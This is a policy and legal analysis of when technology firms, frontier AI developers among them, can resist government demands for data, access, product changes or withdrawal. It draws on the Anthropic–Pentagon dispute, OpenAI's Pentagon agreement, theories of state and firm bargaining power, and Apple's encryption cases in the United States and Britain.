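# When AI firms can resist government demands and what it means for oversight

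## What governments ask of technology firms and how firms respond

Governments want many things that only technology firms can supply, such as a suspect's messages or a new phone feature, and the firms sometimes refuse. In February, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company would not lift two limits on military use that the Pentagon wanted removed. In June, Anthropic took its two newest models offline within hours of a letter from the US Commerce Department, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

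One company held out against its government and then, less than four months later, gave in to it the same evening. These cases raise the question of what gives a firm bargaining power, meaning the ability to get terms closer to what it wants. The less a party would lose from having no agreement, relative to the other side, the more bargaining power it has. This matters for the oversight of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A power that lets officials make a developer add a safeguard may also let other officials make it remove one, so it is not obvious how much bargaining power developers should have.

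### Four kinds of demand

A data demand is an order or request to hand over information a firm already holds, as when police serve a warrant on an email provider. AI developers now receive them too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, received 620 requests for non-content data (such as account details), 146 for content (users' prompts and the model's answers) and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Half a year earlier, the figures in its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* were 224, 75 and 10. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a US case in which investigators already had a ChatGPT user's prompts and wanted to know who had typed them. The user had shared the prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover FBI officer.

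An access demand is an order or request to let officials, or testers they choose, use or inspect a system. In June, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) described one such request, in which the US government reportedly pressed Meta to share its models for review. When a government body evaluates a model before the public can use it, this is usually called pre-release testing.

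A change demand is an order or request to build, alter or remove a feature, including a safeguard. Examples include a transport ministry's order that carmakers fit seat belts and the Pentagon's demand in February. A stop demand is an order or request to withhold, restrict or withdraw a product, such as a recall order for faulty toasters or the Commerce Department's letter.

These demands involve quite different amounts of work for the firm. Data is already on a server, and retrieving it takes a clerk and perhaps a lawyer. Any serious damage comes later, when customers find out. After Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, forecasts of lost business for US technology companies ran from $35 billion to $180 billion, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018). Providing access takes somewhat more work than it seems to, because testers need a working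 system, computing power and people to answer their questions. Anthropic promised the US government all three in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Meeting a demand to change a product takes engineers, and their changes may make the product worse. During the June dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported misuse technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old filter had. The government lifted its order eighteen days after sending it, whereas switching the models off had taken hours. Stopping costs the firm sales, but it takes no skill and no cooperation beyond switching the product off, and officials can see at once whether the firm has complied. A government can therefore use a stop demand to press its other demands. If it cannot write the code itself, it can keep the product off the market until the firm does.

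These kinds of demand also affect one another. Abdalla noted that governments can obtain only what a company has collected and kept, so choices about product design and retention determine what a data demand can yield. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had begun keeping customer data for thirty days with Fable 5, one of the two withdrawn models, to help it study attempts to get around the safeguards. This safety measure also leaves thirty days of conversations that a government could obtain with a warrant.

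### Orders, contract terms and requests

How far a firm can resist a demand depends partly on the form of the demand. A legal order, such as a subpoena compelling someone to produce evidence, rests on a statute or a court's authority. The law sets the penalty for disobeying, and the firm can ask a judge whether the official had the power to issue the order. The Commerce letter was also an order, though Rozenshtein pointed out that the government had not made its legal basis public.

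A contract term binds a firm only because the firm agreed to it, and a firm that refuses a term ordinarily just loses the sale. The Pentagon said it would buy only from AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei conceded that the Department was entitled to choose its suppliers. But in the February dispute, according to Amodei, officials also tried to compel Anthropic to sign by threatening to label it a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for national defence.

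Officials may also make a request without saying what will happen if the firm refuses. When such pressure is coercive, it is called "jawboning". Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* uses the term for officials threatening regulation or withholding benefits to make AI providers change their models. (The Initiative's members are technology companies, civil-society groups and academics.) Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a request is jawboning. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI had restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request. An executive order earlier that month had described government vetting as voluntary, and OpenAI said it did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default. The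 Commerce Department had effectively banned a rival's models two weeks before, so no official needed to mention a penalty. It is reasonable to guess that the ban influenced OpenAI, but it remains a guess.

Firms have some reason to worry about refusing a government request. *Cooperation or Resistance?* mentions a telephone company that claimed to have lost government contracts after it declined to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) in the years after September 2001. A request also gives the firm little to show a judge. The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* tell member companies to ask for demands in writing, with the legal basis and the name, title and signature of the official responsible. A written demand gives the firm something a court can examine, and if the official refuses to provide one, the firm learns something about how well founded the demand was.

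### Home states, host states and model weights

A firm's home state is the country where it has its headquarters, leadership and main assets. A host state is any other country where it has users or revenue. The United States is the home state of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Britain and France are host states. A host state can fine a firm or block its service, but the firm can give up that market as a last resort. It has no comparable way out of its home state, where its directors live and most of its staff work.

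A firm may resist its own government while complying with a foreign one. In January 2006 Google publicly refused a US subpoena for its users' search queries, and days later it launched a Chinese search engine that filtered out words such as "democracy" to comply with Chinese censorship law. According to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, many commentators suspected that Google refused the subpoena to improve its reputation on privacy while critics were attacking it over China.

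With AI models, it also matters whether officials obtain the model's weights or only access to the model. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. A frontier developer's customers usually don't receive the weights. They use the model through a chat page or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests) and receive only its answers. The model itself runs on servers that the developer controls or rents.

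A developer that keeps a model's weights can log what users do, update its filters and cut a customer off. A government with its own copy no longer needs the developer's cooperation, and its engineers can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Nobody can reliably take back a copied file, so a developer that has published a model's weights cannot fully obey a later demand to stop the model's use. OpenAI relied on this difference between access and possession in its own deal with the Pentagon. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the military uses the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety systems itself. It does not supply models for "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, where it could see much less of what the models were doing.

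Safeguards limit what a model will do or what it may be used for, and they can be technical or written into a contract or usage policy. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, whoever makes them, and usually add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and block what looks harmful. Contracts and usage policies prohibit uses that the model may still be capable of. Lawyers can quickly delete a contractual limit without changing the model, while removing a trained limit requires engineers. The weakness of a contractual limit is that the developer has to notice a breach before it can object. OpenAI wanted to run its own classifiers partly so that it could check whether the military was keeping to the agreed limits.

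A government demand may cover a firm's contractual limits on how its model is used but not the model's own refusals. A Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Read literally, this applies only to contract terms, so a developer could remove every restriction from the contract and still deliver a model that refused some instructions.

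### What a firm can do

Firms most often comply, though some do so more willingly than others. The United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur* on freedom of expression described companies that assist state censorship and surveillance "under protest, in silent acquiescence or as willing participants". Anthropic complied under protest in June, disabling the models and publishing its objections the same day.

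A firm can ask officials to narrow a demand instead of refusing it. The *Implementation Guidelines* advise companies to seek clarification or modification from the officials concerned and to read demands for personal information narrowly, for instance by disclosing data only on users in the requesting country. A firm can also sue. After the Pentagon confirmed the supply-chain label, Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic would do so. A third option is to redesign the product so that the firm has nothing to hand over. CyberInsider reported that Proton VPN, a service that conceals its users' internet connections, received 47 legally binding requests in the first half of 2026 and met none of them because it keeps no connection logs.

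A firm can also respond publicly. When the US government sought a court order in 2016 to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, Apple published a letter to its customers about the importance of encryption. A firm under pressure from a host state can ask its home state for help, and the *Implementation Guidelines* encourage direct contact between the two governments. The Trump administration has gone much further, making trade threats against the European Union over the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Finally, a firm can leave the market. Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* leaves that choice to each company, and mentions members who believe they protect users better by staying.

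Firms cannot use all of these responses every time. When the demand comes from its home state, a firm has no friendlier government to call on and, in practice, cannot leave the market. Redesign takes months, so it mostly helps against the next demand. A lawsuit can also be too slow. In June, Anthropic had its models offline within hours, before any court could realistically have heard a challenge.

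### What counts as success

In this report, resistance succeeds when the firm ends up with better terms than the government first demanded. Officials may drop the demand, narrow it, accept a long delay, or give something in return for what they wanted. Apple's 2016 case ended when the government found another way into the phone, so Apple escaped the order without winning a ruling on it. In 2006, Google had to hand over some of the search records but not all. Microsoft refused in 2013 to produce emails stored in Ireland, and the dispute was still before the Supreme Court in early 2018, more than four years after the warrant was issued. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is closer to a trade, in which the military may use the models for "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI keeps control of how they run.

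Any assessment of a firm's resistance also has to include what the firm lost. Anthropic did not give up its two limits, and the government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists this among other measures the government took. The outcome looks like a win for Anthropic if judged only by the contract wording, but a defeat if judged only by the lost business.

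A more serious problem with the evidence is that the known cases are a skewed sample, because the press covers open fights but rarely quiet compliance. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied without objection with subpoenas similar to the one Google contested in 2006. Before Apple fought a court order in 2016, it had complied with similar orders at least seventy times. AT&T began helping the NSA copy internet traffic in October 2001, and the public learned of it from an engineer and from leaked documents. Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of international cables during the Second World War and for some thirty years afterwards, until a Senate inquiry exposed the programme in 1976.

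Secrecy orders prohibit firms from disclosing other cases. Microsoft sued in 2016 because prosecutors routinely barred it, often indefinitely, from telling customers that it had handed over their data. The Global Network Initiative assesses how its members respond to governments but keeps the individual assessments confidential. Even the June letter is known mainly from Anthropic's description of it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

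Firms' own statistics give a partial picture of how they respond to government requests. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests and 62 of 75 content requests, while Anthropic did so for 7 of 20 non-content requests and both content requests. When a firm disclosed nothing, it may have resisted the request or never had the data. The figures also cover only demands for data, so they would not show a developer quietly weakening a safeguard because an official called.

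The skew probably makes firms look more defiant than they are. It may also make them look more likely to win in court than they are, because the *Implementation Guidelines* suggest that companies choose which demands to challenge partly by the likelihood of success. But some successful resistance is also missed, because it rarely makes the news when an official narrows a request after a call from the firm's lawyer.

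## Four views on who has the upper hand

Writers on technology and government disagree about who usually wins when a firm resists a government's demands. Some think states win whenever they really want to. Others think the largest technology firms have become powers in their own right. A third group thinks the result depends on which state is making the demand. A fourth is less concerned with who wins and values a firm's power to refuse as a check on government. Most of these writers were thinking of search engines, phones and social networks, so their arguments do not always apply to frontier AI developers.

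### States prevail when they choose to

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argue that states can control internet companies because a company is always physically somewhere. It employs people, rents offices and keeps money in banks, so a state can arrest the people, search the offices and freeze the money. A firm that keeps all of this abroad still needs intermediaries such as internet providers and payment companies to reach local customers, and the state can order them to cut the firm off. *Who Controls the Internet?* rejects the internet activist John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace.

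According to *Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr 2019), Goldsmith had argued earlier that governments can regulate internet users, hardware and software on their territory, as well as the local effects of what people do abroad. He and Wu also thought this was good, because only territorial governments can provide public goods and deal properly with fraud, viruses and spam. In *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns*, a decade later, the law professor Woods saw little reason to revise this view. Governments were requiring firms to store data locally, courts were ordering them to remove content, and firms were adapting their products to each country's law. Woods argued that a firm ultimately has to comply or leave the market.

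An older argument about mines and oil wells, the "obsolescing bargain" described by the economist Raymond Vernon in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), suggests that a firm's position also weakens with time. Suppose a company is considering a $1 billion mine that would earn $200 million a year above its running costs. Before it builds, it can take its money to another country, so the government has to offer taxes low enough for the company to recover the billion and make a profit. Once the mine is built, the billion is gone whether the company stays or leaves. The government can then raise its share to $150 million a year, and the company will still prefer the remaining $50 million to nothing.

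Data centres, like mines, cost billions and cannot be moved. But a developer that sells access to its models over the internet may have little more than a sales office in most of the countries where it has customers. On Vernon's reasoning, it should be most exposed to government pressure at home and wherever it has paid for data centres, and least exposed in host states where it has invested almost nothing. A model also differs from ore, which keeps its value in the ground, because customers want the newest model. A government that presses a developer too hard may therefore keep the current model but lose access to the next.

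No case could count against the claim that states prevail when they choose to, because whenever a firm wins, one can reply that the state did not want the thing badly enough. Woods comes close to arguing this way. When Apple refuses the FBI, he writes, the FBI has to convince a judge or a legislature that it is entitled to the data, and since judges and legislatures belong to the state, the state still has the final word. That may well be right about sovereignty, but it does not show that the state has more bargaining power. Congress's ability to pass a law next year does not help an investigator who needs a phone opened this month. Woods also concedes that firms can go on making money for "quite some time" while a government works up the will to punish them, and he calls it an open empirical question how far they can push.

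Goldsmith and Wu's side can answer by predicting that firms will resist while the penalties are fines and angry letters, and give in once officials block the product, arrest employees or raid offices, which are the measures Woods lists. If a firm kept refusing after a determined state had taken all these measures, and still kept its business there, that would be real evidence against the view. Woods adds that resistance tends to provoke stronger measures. Governments that cannot get data from foreign firms start requiring firms to store it locally, so a firm that resists successfully this year may face a better-equipped state a few years later.

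### Large firms are powers in their own right

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* magazine in 2021 that the world had entered a "technopolar moment". His *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* says a handful of companies have amassed enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security from states. *What is a technopolar world?*, from Bremmer's company GZERO Media, lists two sources of that power. The firms dominate the digital space where billions of people spend part of every day, and they provide infrastructure that governments and economies need to function. *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) gives the example of Ukraine, which relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites to stay online after the Russian invasion and so came to depend on Elon Musk's decisions.

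Bremmer recalled in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that he had sketched several possible futures, including one in which states reassert control over a fragmented internet. He did not claim that the firms had already won.

Eichensehr examined the companies' own version of the idea. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in 2017 that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland". Eichensehr took this to mean two things: that the companies are the equals of governments, and that they are neutral between them. She found some merit in the first claim. Facebook had more daily users in 2018 than China had people. Apple ranked several places above Switzerland in a list of governments and corporations by revenue. In 2014 a group of firms including Microsoft and Cisco removed over 43,000 copies of spying tools that a Chinese state-linked group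 had planted on computers around the world. No government led or designed the operation.

Eichensehr's account of when firms fight governments is more useful here than user numbers and revenue, which do not by themselves enable a firm to refuse a demand. She pictures governments, companies and users as the corners of a triangle. A company fights a government when it believes, and can credibly argue, that it is defending its users. It gives in when it sees the users and the government on the same side, as when a democracy passes a law on hate speech and asks the company to take down posts that break it. The account is harder to apply outside democracies, where laws may not reflect what users want. Apple, for example, removed apps that evade censorship from its Chinese store and argued that Chinese users were still better off with Apple than without it. Eichensehr thought this might be a reasonable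 judgement or a convenient excuse.

The government may itself be the user of a frontier developer's system. A developer that refuses a military use is protecting the people the system would watch or target, most of whom are not its customers. Its other customers may sympathize, but that alliance is looser than Apple's with iPhone owners.

The most important claim about bargaining power is that governments now need services they cannot replace. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that governments regulate companies on which their own operations depend. In the Pentagon dispute, Claude was the only AI model on some classified systems, and *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) counts this as a source of leverage for Anthropic. The firm knows that officials who have no other supplier will lose the service if they break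 off talks.

Woods objects that none of this makes a firm a rival to the state. When a few chains such as Costco and Target replace many family businesses, he argues, the tax authority faces firms with better lawyers, more lobbyists and offshore shelters. But it also has professional accounts to audit and far fewer taxpayers to deal with. Its work may become more expensive, yet nobody concludes that Walmart is sovereign. Companies still have to ask the state for the rules they want. Eichensehr concedes much of this. Wherever a company has assets, it must obey local law or leave, a choice Switzerland never faces.

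The case that firms are powerful can rest on states' dependence on them, without calling firms "sovereign". A state that could pass a law against a firm next year may still have to accept the firm's terms today if it has no substitute. This dependence lasts until a rival can supply the same thing, which for AI models may take months. It also gives officials a motive to take control of the firm or build up a competitor. Opinio Juris described Anthropic's exclusive position as a source of both leverage and "exploitable pressure points".

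### It depends on which state is asking

Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, starts from the assumption that a state can compel the companies under its jurisdiction, even to betray people in other countries. A firm can therefore keep its promises to foreign customers only if its home state lets it. Chander finds that the United States, China and the European Union have all begun to act on this assumption. They increasingly demand what he calls "immunity from foreign jurisdiction", which means that a company may provide a sensitive service only if no foreign government can give it orders. France's standard for secure cloud services, for instance, caps non-EU ownership of a provider at 24% for any single owner and 39% in total.

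These rules are useful evidence of what governments believe, because keeping out foreign suppliers reduces competition and raises prices. A government that trusted foreign firms to resist their home states could avoid both. But the evidence is ambiguous, because a government that only wanted to help local cloud companies would write much the same rules. Chander himself notes that real security worries are hard to separate from ordinary protectionism.

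Firms have tried hard to convince host states of their independence, and Chander finds limits to everything they have tried:

- A firm can encrypt data so that it cannot read the data itself, but then it cannot search the data, filter spam or target advertisements either. Most firms therefore keep the keys, and a state can compel a firm to share whatever the firm can read.
- A firm can put a local partner in charge of its data. Microsoft did this in Germany in 2015, and the two companies ended the arrangement three years later because of high prices and technical problems.
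- A firm can move its headquarters. Shein, a clothing company that began in China, moved to Singapore, but it still depends on Chinese suppliers.
- A firm can combine several of these measures. TikTok offered the US government storage on an American company's servers, officers who were American citizens, and a switch with which officials could turn off the app. Congress still passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owners to sell it or face a ban.

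A frontier developer is in much the same position as a firm that keeps the keys, because it has to run a model to sell the model's answers, and a state with authority over the developer can tell it what to run. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied the idea of foreign jurisdiction to model weights, issuing a rule that restricted the transfer abroad of the most advanced models' weights unless the developer had published them. The restrictions depended on where the recipient's parent company had its headquarters as well as where the computers were. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

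Woods describes the same unevenness from the firms' side. He calls internet companies arbitrageurs, meaning they profit from differences between countries' laws, and he expects them to appease one government while challenging another. Apple refused to help the FBI open an iPhone, and the next year it built a data centre in China to comply with Chinese law. Firms also differ from one another, and Cellebrite sells the police a way into iPhones that Apple will not unlock.

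Apple defied its home state and accommodated a host state, which counts against the view that the home state always wins. Chander argues that American firms sue their own government partly to impress foreign ones, but that explains only why a firm would sue, not why it would ever win. The home state seems to have the most potential power over a firm, while its courts and legislature decide how much of that power officials may use. The Chinese government faces fewer such limits, and Apple had a great deal of business to lose in China. So the outcome would depend both on how much of the firm a state can reach and on how freely its officials can act. An American developer is most at risk if its own government finds a way around the courts.

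### A firm's power to refuse is a check worth keeping

Scholars long worried that large technology companies made surveillance easier. A government can control a few big firms more easily than many small ones, and the firms have reasons to help, such as pleasing regulators or selling data. Rozenshtein, in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, argued that this account was incomplete. Because people have entrusted so much of their data to a few companies, those companies now stand between the government and its citizens, and they have both the motive and the means to obstruct surveillance.

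*Surveillance Intermediaries* describes three ways a firm can resist government surveillance demands. It can do only what the law requires and sue when it has a case. It can design its products to make surveillance harder, which Rozenshtein calls "technological unilateralism". It can also lobby legislators and appeal to the public. Lawsuits and lobbying matter because they draw in other parts of the government. Judges have to rule on what might otherwise have been a private arrangement, and legislators have to take a position. Within the executive branch, agencies that deal with trade or foreign relations may object to what the police want.

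Rozenshtein therefore approves when a firm sues or lobbies, because this leaves the decision to judges and elected officials and so strengthens public control over surveillance, but not when a firm makes the decision itself by building a product nobody can lawfully search.

Companies also do not reliably protect privacy. *Cooperation or Resistance?* reports that Facebook, Google and Twitter each handed over at least some information in response to about 80% of US law enforcement requests in the first half of 2017. In the same year, all three supported a successful campaign to free internet providers from privacy obligations to their customers. Firms can lobby for or against privacy depending on which suits their business. Rozenshtein accepts that companies have idiosyncratic views and that the market does not reliably push them towards what the public wants. But his argument requires only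 that their interests clash with the government's often enough to bring the hard questions before a judge or a legislature. Companies need not be virtuous for that to happen, and a high rate of compliance does not undermine the argument if most requests are lawful.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, applied the same reasoning to the February dispute. He thought the threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk was grossly disproportionate. He defended the company's right not to sell, arguing that the Pentagon could find another supplier and that "neither side gets to conscript the other." But he did not think a company should decide how the military uses what it buys, any more than Lockheed Martin should sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. He asked readers who sympathised with Anthropic to imagine a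 later president who wanted to drop xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it would not support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, and he argued that this president should be free to do so.

He also argued, on practical grounds, that if Anthropic held firm, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". A law would still apply if the government changed suppliers or a new president took office. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the military must disclose about their use.

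Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also appealed to Congress's authority. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, quoted him as calling Anthropic's position "undemocratic" because the company wanted to add rules to those Congress had passed. By his argument, the military may do whatever existing law allows. Rozenshtein replied in effect that existing law is out of date, because legislators wrote the surveillance statutes long before AI could monitor millions of people at once. He wanted Congress to write new rules and did not think its silence settled the matter.

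The difficulty is that Congress had not written these rules. Another analysis in Lawfare called the current arrangement "regulation by contract" and judged it profoundly inadequate, but in February there was no statute to replace it. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposed that the executive should need congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Members of Congress have since made their own proposals, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviewed. Even if Anthropic's refusal failed as a veto, it may have worked as lobbying by helping to prompt these proposals. Its contribution is hard to judge because reports that the military had used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president drew attention to the subject in the same month.

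### Where the views part

The four views disagree on five points on which cases can provide evidence. Some predictions in the table extend the authors' arguments, since most of the authors were not writing about AI and Rozenshtein was writing mainly about American agencies.

| Disputed point | States prevail when they choose to | Large firms are powers | It depends on which state asks | Refusal is a useful check |
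|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can design put compliance out of reach? | Only until lawmakers forbid the design or order a new one | Yes, since firms decide what their products can do | Only for data the firm cannot read, and a state with enough hold on the firm can order a redesign | Yes, and sometimes too well, because it also blocks lawful searches |
| Are exit threats credible? | Rarely, and least where the firm has sunk money | Yes, where the state has no substitute | Against a host state perhaps, against the home state no | They matter less than lawsuits, design and lobbying |
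| What do courts add? | Delay, after which the state can change the law | A place to fight when the firm can claim to defend its users | A good deal where judges are independent, little elsewhere | A great deal, because judges examine what officials would otherwise settle in private |
| Does being indispensable protect a firm? | For a while, until the state finds a substitute or takes control | Yes, this is the main source of its power | More against host states than against the home state | Only while no rival will supply the same thing without limits |
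| How far can host states reach? | As far as the firm's local staff, assets and intermediaries | Not far, if they need the service | Until the home state gives a contrary order | As far as local courts and legislatures allow |

On all four views, a firm can design its products so that even the firm cannot reach some of the data. The views differ on what happens next. If states prevail whenever they choose to, a design that keeps the police out of data should soon lead to a law against it or an order to build a way in. Apple's disputes over encryption are the main test of this prediction. Design may help a frontier developer less than a phone maker, because a company that trained a model can usually retrain it, and so can hardly claim that a government's demand to change it is impossible to meet.

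A threat to leave should work only if the state would lose more from the departure than the firm would. Chander points out that companies leave countries by choice, because the host state expels them, or because their home state forbids them to stay. A firm can bargain only with a departure that it chooses. Google's withdrawal from China is one test of whether the government softened its demand before the firm left. A government that lets a firm go without changing anything shows that the threat did not worry it.

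A court victory for a company supports Rozenshtein's view if officials obey the ruling and change what they do, but it supports Goldsmith and Wu's if the government soon gets the same thing through a new statute or another power. For this reason, it is necessary to look at what happens after the first ruling in both Microsoft's case over emails in Ireland and Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, in which a judge granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

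The views disagree most sharply about whether being indispensable protects a firm, and the Pentagon dispute is close to a direct test of this. Anthropic had an exclusive position on some classified systems, but OpenAI was ready to sign a contract. OpenAI's willingness does not settle the question, because a substitute may take months to install and may turn out worse. Bremmer's view would gain support if officials softened their terms while they waited for a substitute, and would lose support if they accepted the disruption in order to punish the firm.

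Host states have less leverage over frontier developers than they had over social networks, because a developer can delay a launch in one country without closing much of an office there. EU and UK requests for access to frontier models will show how much a large market or a skilled testing body can make up for this. An absolute conflict of laws, in which one state orders what another forbids, could test Chander's argument more clearly. American law bars communications providers from giving the contents of messages directly to foreign governments, and Chinese law bars companies from sending data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. If the US government forbade a developer to show a model to European testers while European law required it, the developer would have to disobey one of them, and Chander's reasoning implies that it would disobey Europe.

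## Whether a product designed so that the firm cannot comply protects it

### Who holds the key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A firm can answer a demand for encrypted data only if it has the key. By default, Apple has the keys to much of what people keep in iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* explains that the company keeps these keys in its data centres so that it can help customers who forget a password recover their photos and backups. The same keys let Apple decrypt a backup for police who bring a warrant.

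With end-to-end encryption, only the users' own devices have the keys. On a messaging app such as WhatsApp, it works roughly like this:

1. Each phone creates a matching pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to WhatsApp, which gives it to anyone who wants to write to that phone.
2. The sender's phone combines its own private key with the recipient's public key to produce a secret number. The recipient's phone can produce the same number from the other two halves, and nobody else can.
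3. The sender's phone scrambles the message with that number, WhatsApp's servers pass it along, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it.

Police who serve a warrant on WhatsApp may learn who wrote to whom, but WhatsApp cannot give them the contents of the messages. iCloud's optional Advanced Data Protection (ADP) setting does much the same for stored files. When a customer turns it on, Apple deletes its copies of the encryption keys for most of the data, leaving them only on the customer's devices.

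Investigators can get around this by hacking the suspect's phone, where the messages are readable. Otherwise they have to get the firm to redesign the product so that the firm can read the data again, which turns their data demand into a change demand. The redesign affects more than one investigation. Ben Collier, who chairs the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British group opposed to such orders, argues in its *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* that once a provider can decrypt its customers' data, criminals can threaten its staff and any government in the world can send it a legal order. A firm that cannot read the data can tell every government so, until it builds a way in for one of them.

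### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. Apple gave investigators the phone's iCloud backups, which it could decrypt, but the latest was made about six weeks before the attack. Anything newer was on the phone, which was locked with a passcode that Apple did not know.

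A four-digit passcode has 10,000 combinations. The phone took about 80 milliseconds to check each one, so a computer could have tried them all in under 15 minutes. But the phone made users wait longer and longer after wrong guesses, and it could be set to erase its keys after the tenth.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI get past these protections by supplying software that would switch off the automatic erasure, remove the delays and let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand. The software would work only on this phone, and Apple could keep it on its own premises. The FBI could not write the software itself, because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has cryptographically signed. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

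The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work. The Supreme Court had used it in 1977 to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. Under that decision, judges consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the investigators need its help. Apple replied that the telephone company had only used equipment it already had, whereas Apple would have to create something it thought too dangerous to exist. It also argued that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech, and that other prosecutors would soon want the same tool; Manhattan's district attorney alone had about 175 locked iPhones.

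Another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, was already considering the same law in a Brooklyn drug case that had begun in October 2015. The phone in that case ran an older operating system, so Apple could extract data from it without the passcode, as it had done for investigators many times before. Orenstein nevertheless asked Apple for its views before deciding, and on 29 February 2016 he refused the government's request. He reasoned that Congress had considered but not imposed such duties on firms like Apple, and that the All Writs Act did not let courts grant the government a power that legislators had withheld.

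So Apple faced an order in the case where its design was an obstacle to complying, and won the one where complying would have been easy. Orenstein based his ruling on what the law allowed, and the phone's encryption had little to do with it.

No appeals court settled the disagreement. In March 2016, the day before a hearing in California, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. In Brooklyn it asked a district judge to overrule Orenstein, then withdrew the request in April after someone supplied the passcode. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that an FBI hacking unit had begun asking vendors for help only shortly before the government went to court, and that one vendor was already about 90% of the way to a solution.

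Apple's design helped it by turning a routine request into a public demand for new software, and by giving it an argument about burden that it would not have had with the older phone. Two senators circulated a draft bill in 2016 that would have required firms to make encrypted data readable on a court's order, but it never became law, which suggests that states do not always prevail when they choose to. One reason it failed may be that investigators could often buy a way into locked phones, which made a new law less urgent.

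### Apple and the United Kingdom

The British Parliament did pass such a law in 2016, the Investigatory Powers Act. It lets the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing, give a company a "technical capability notice". The notice requires the company to build and maintain the means to carry out future warrants, which can include removing encryption the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance, as *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. It needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

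The Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025, and the *Washington Post* reported it in February. The tribunal later had the two sides agree on "assumed facts" so that it could hear arguments in public without anyone confirming the notice. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, under the assumed facts, Apple had a duty to be able to disclose data from iCloud backups and to remove encryption "where practicable", for users anywhere in the world. This assumed duty covered ordinary iCloud data as well as data under ADP.

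Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in the UK that February. Its support page announcing the change expressed deep disappointment and did not mention an order. New British customers could no longer use end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including photos, notes and device backups. Another fifteen kinds, such as passwords and health records, remained end-to-end encrypted, as did iMessage and FaceTime. But the loss could also extend to stored messages, because under the standard setting an iCloud backup can include the key to them.

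The US government then took up Apple's case. Donald Trump compared the British demand to something one hears about with China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review. The judges who heard the latest stage of the case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) report that in July 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted a British official who expected the Home Office to have to back down because the US vice-president was very annoyed. They also report that in August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' encrypted data.

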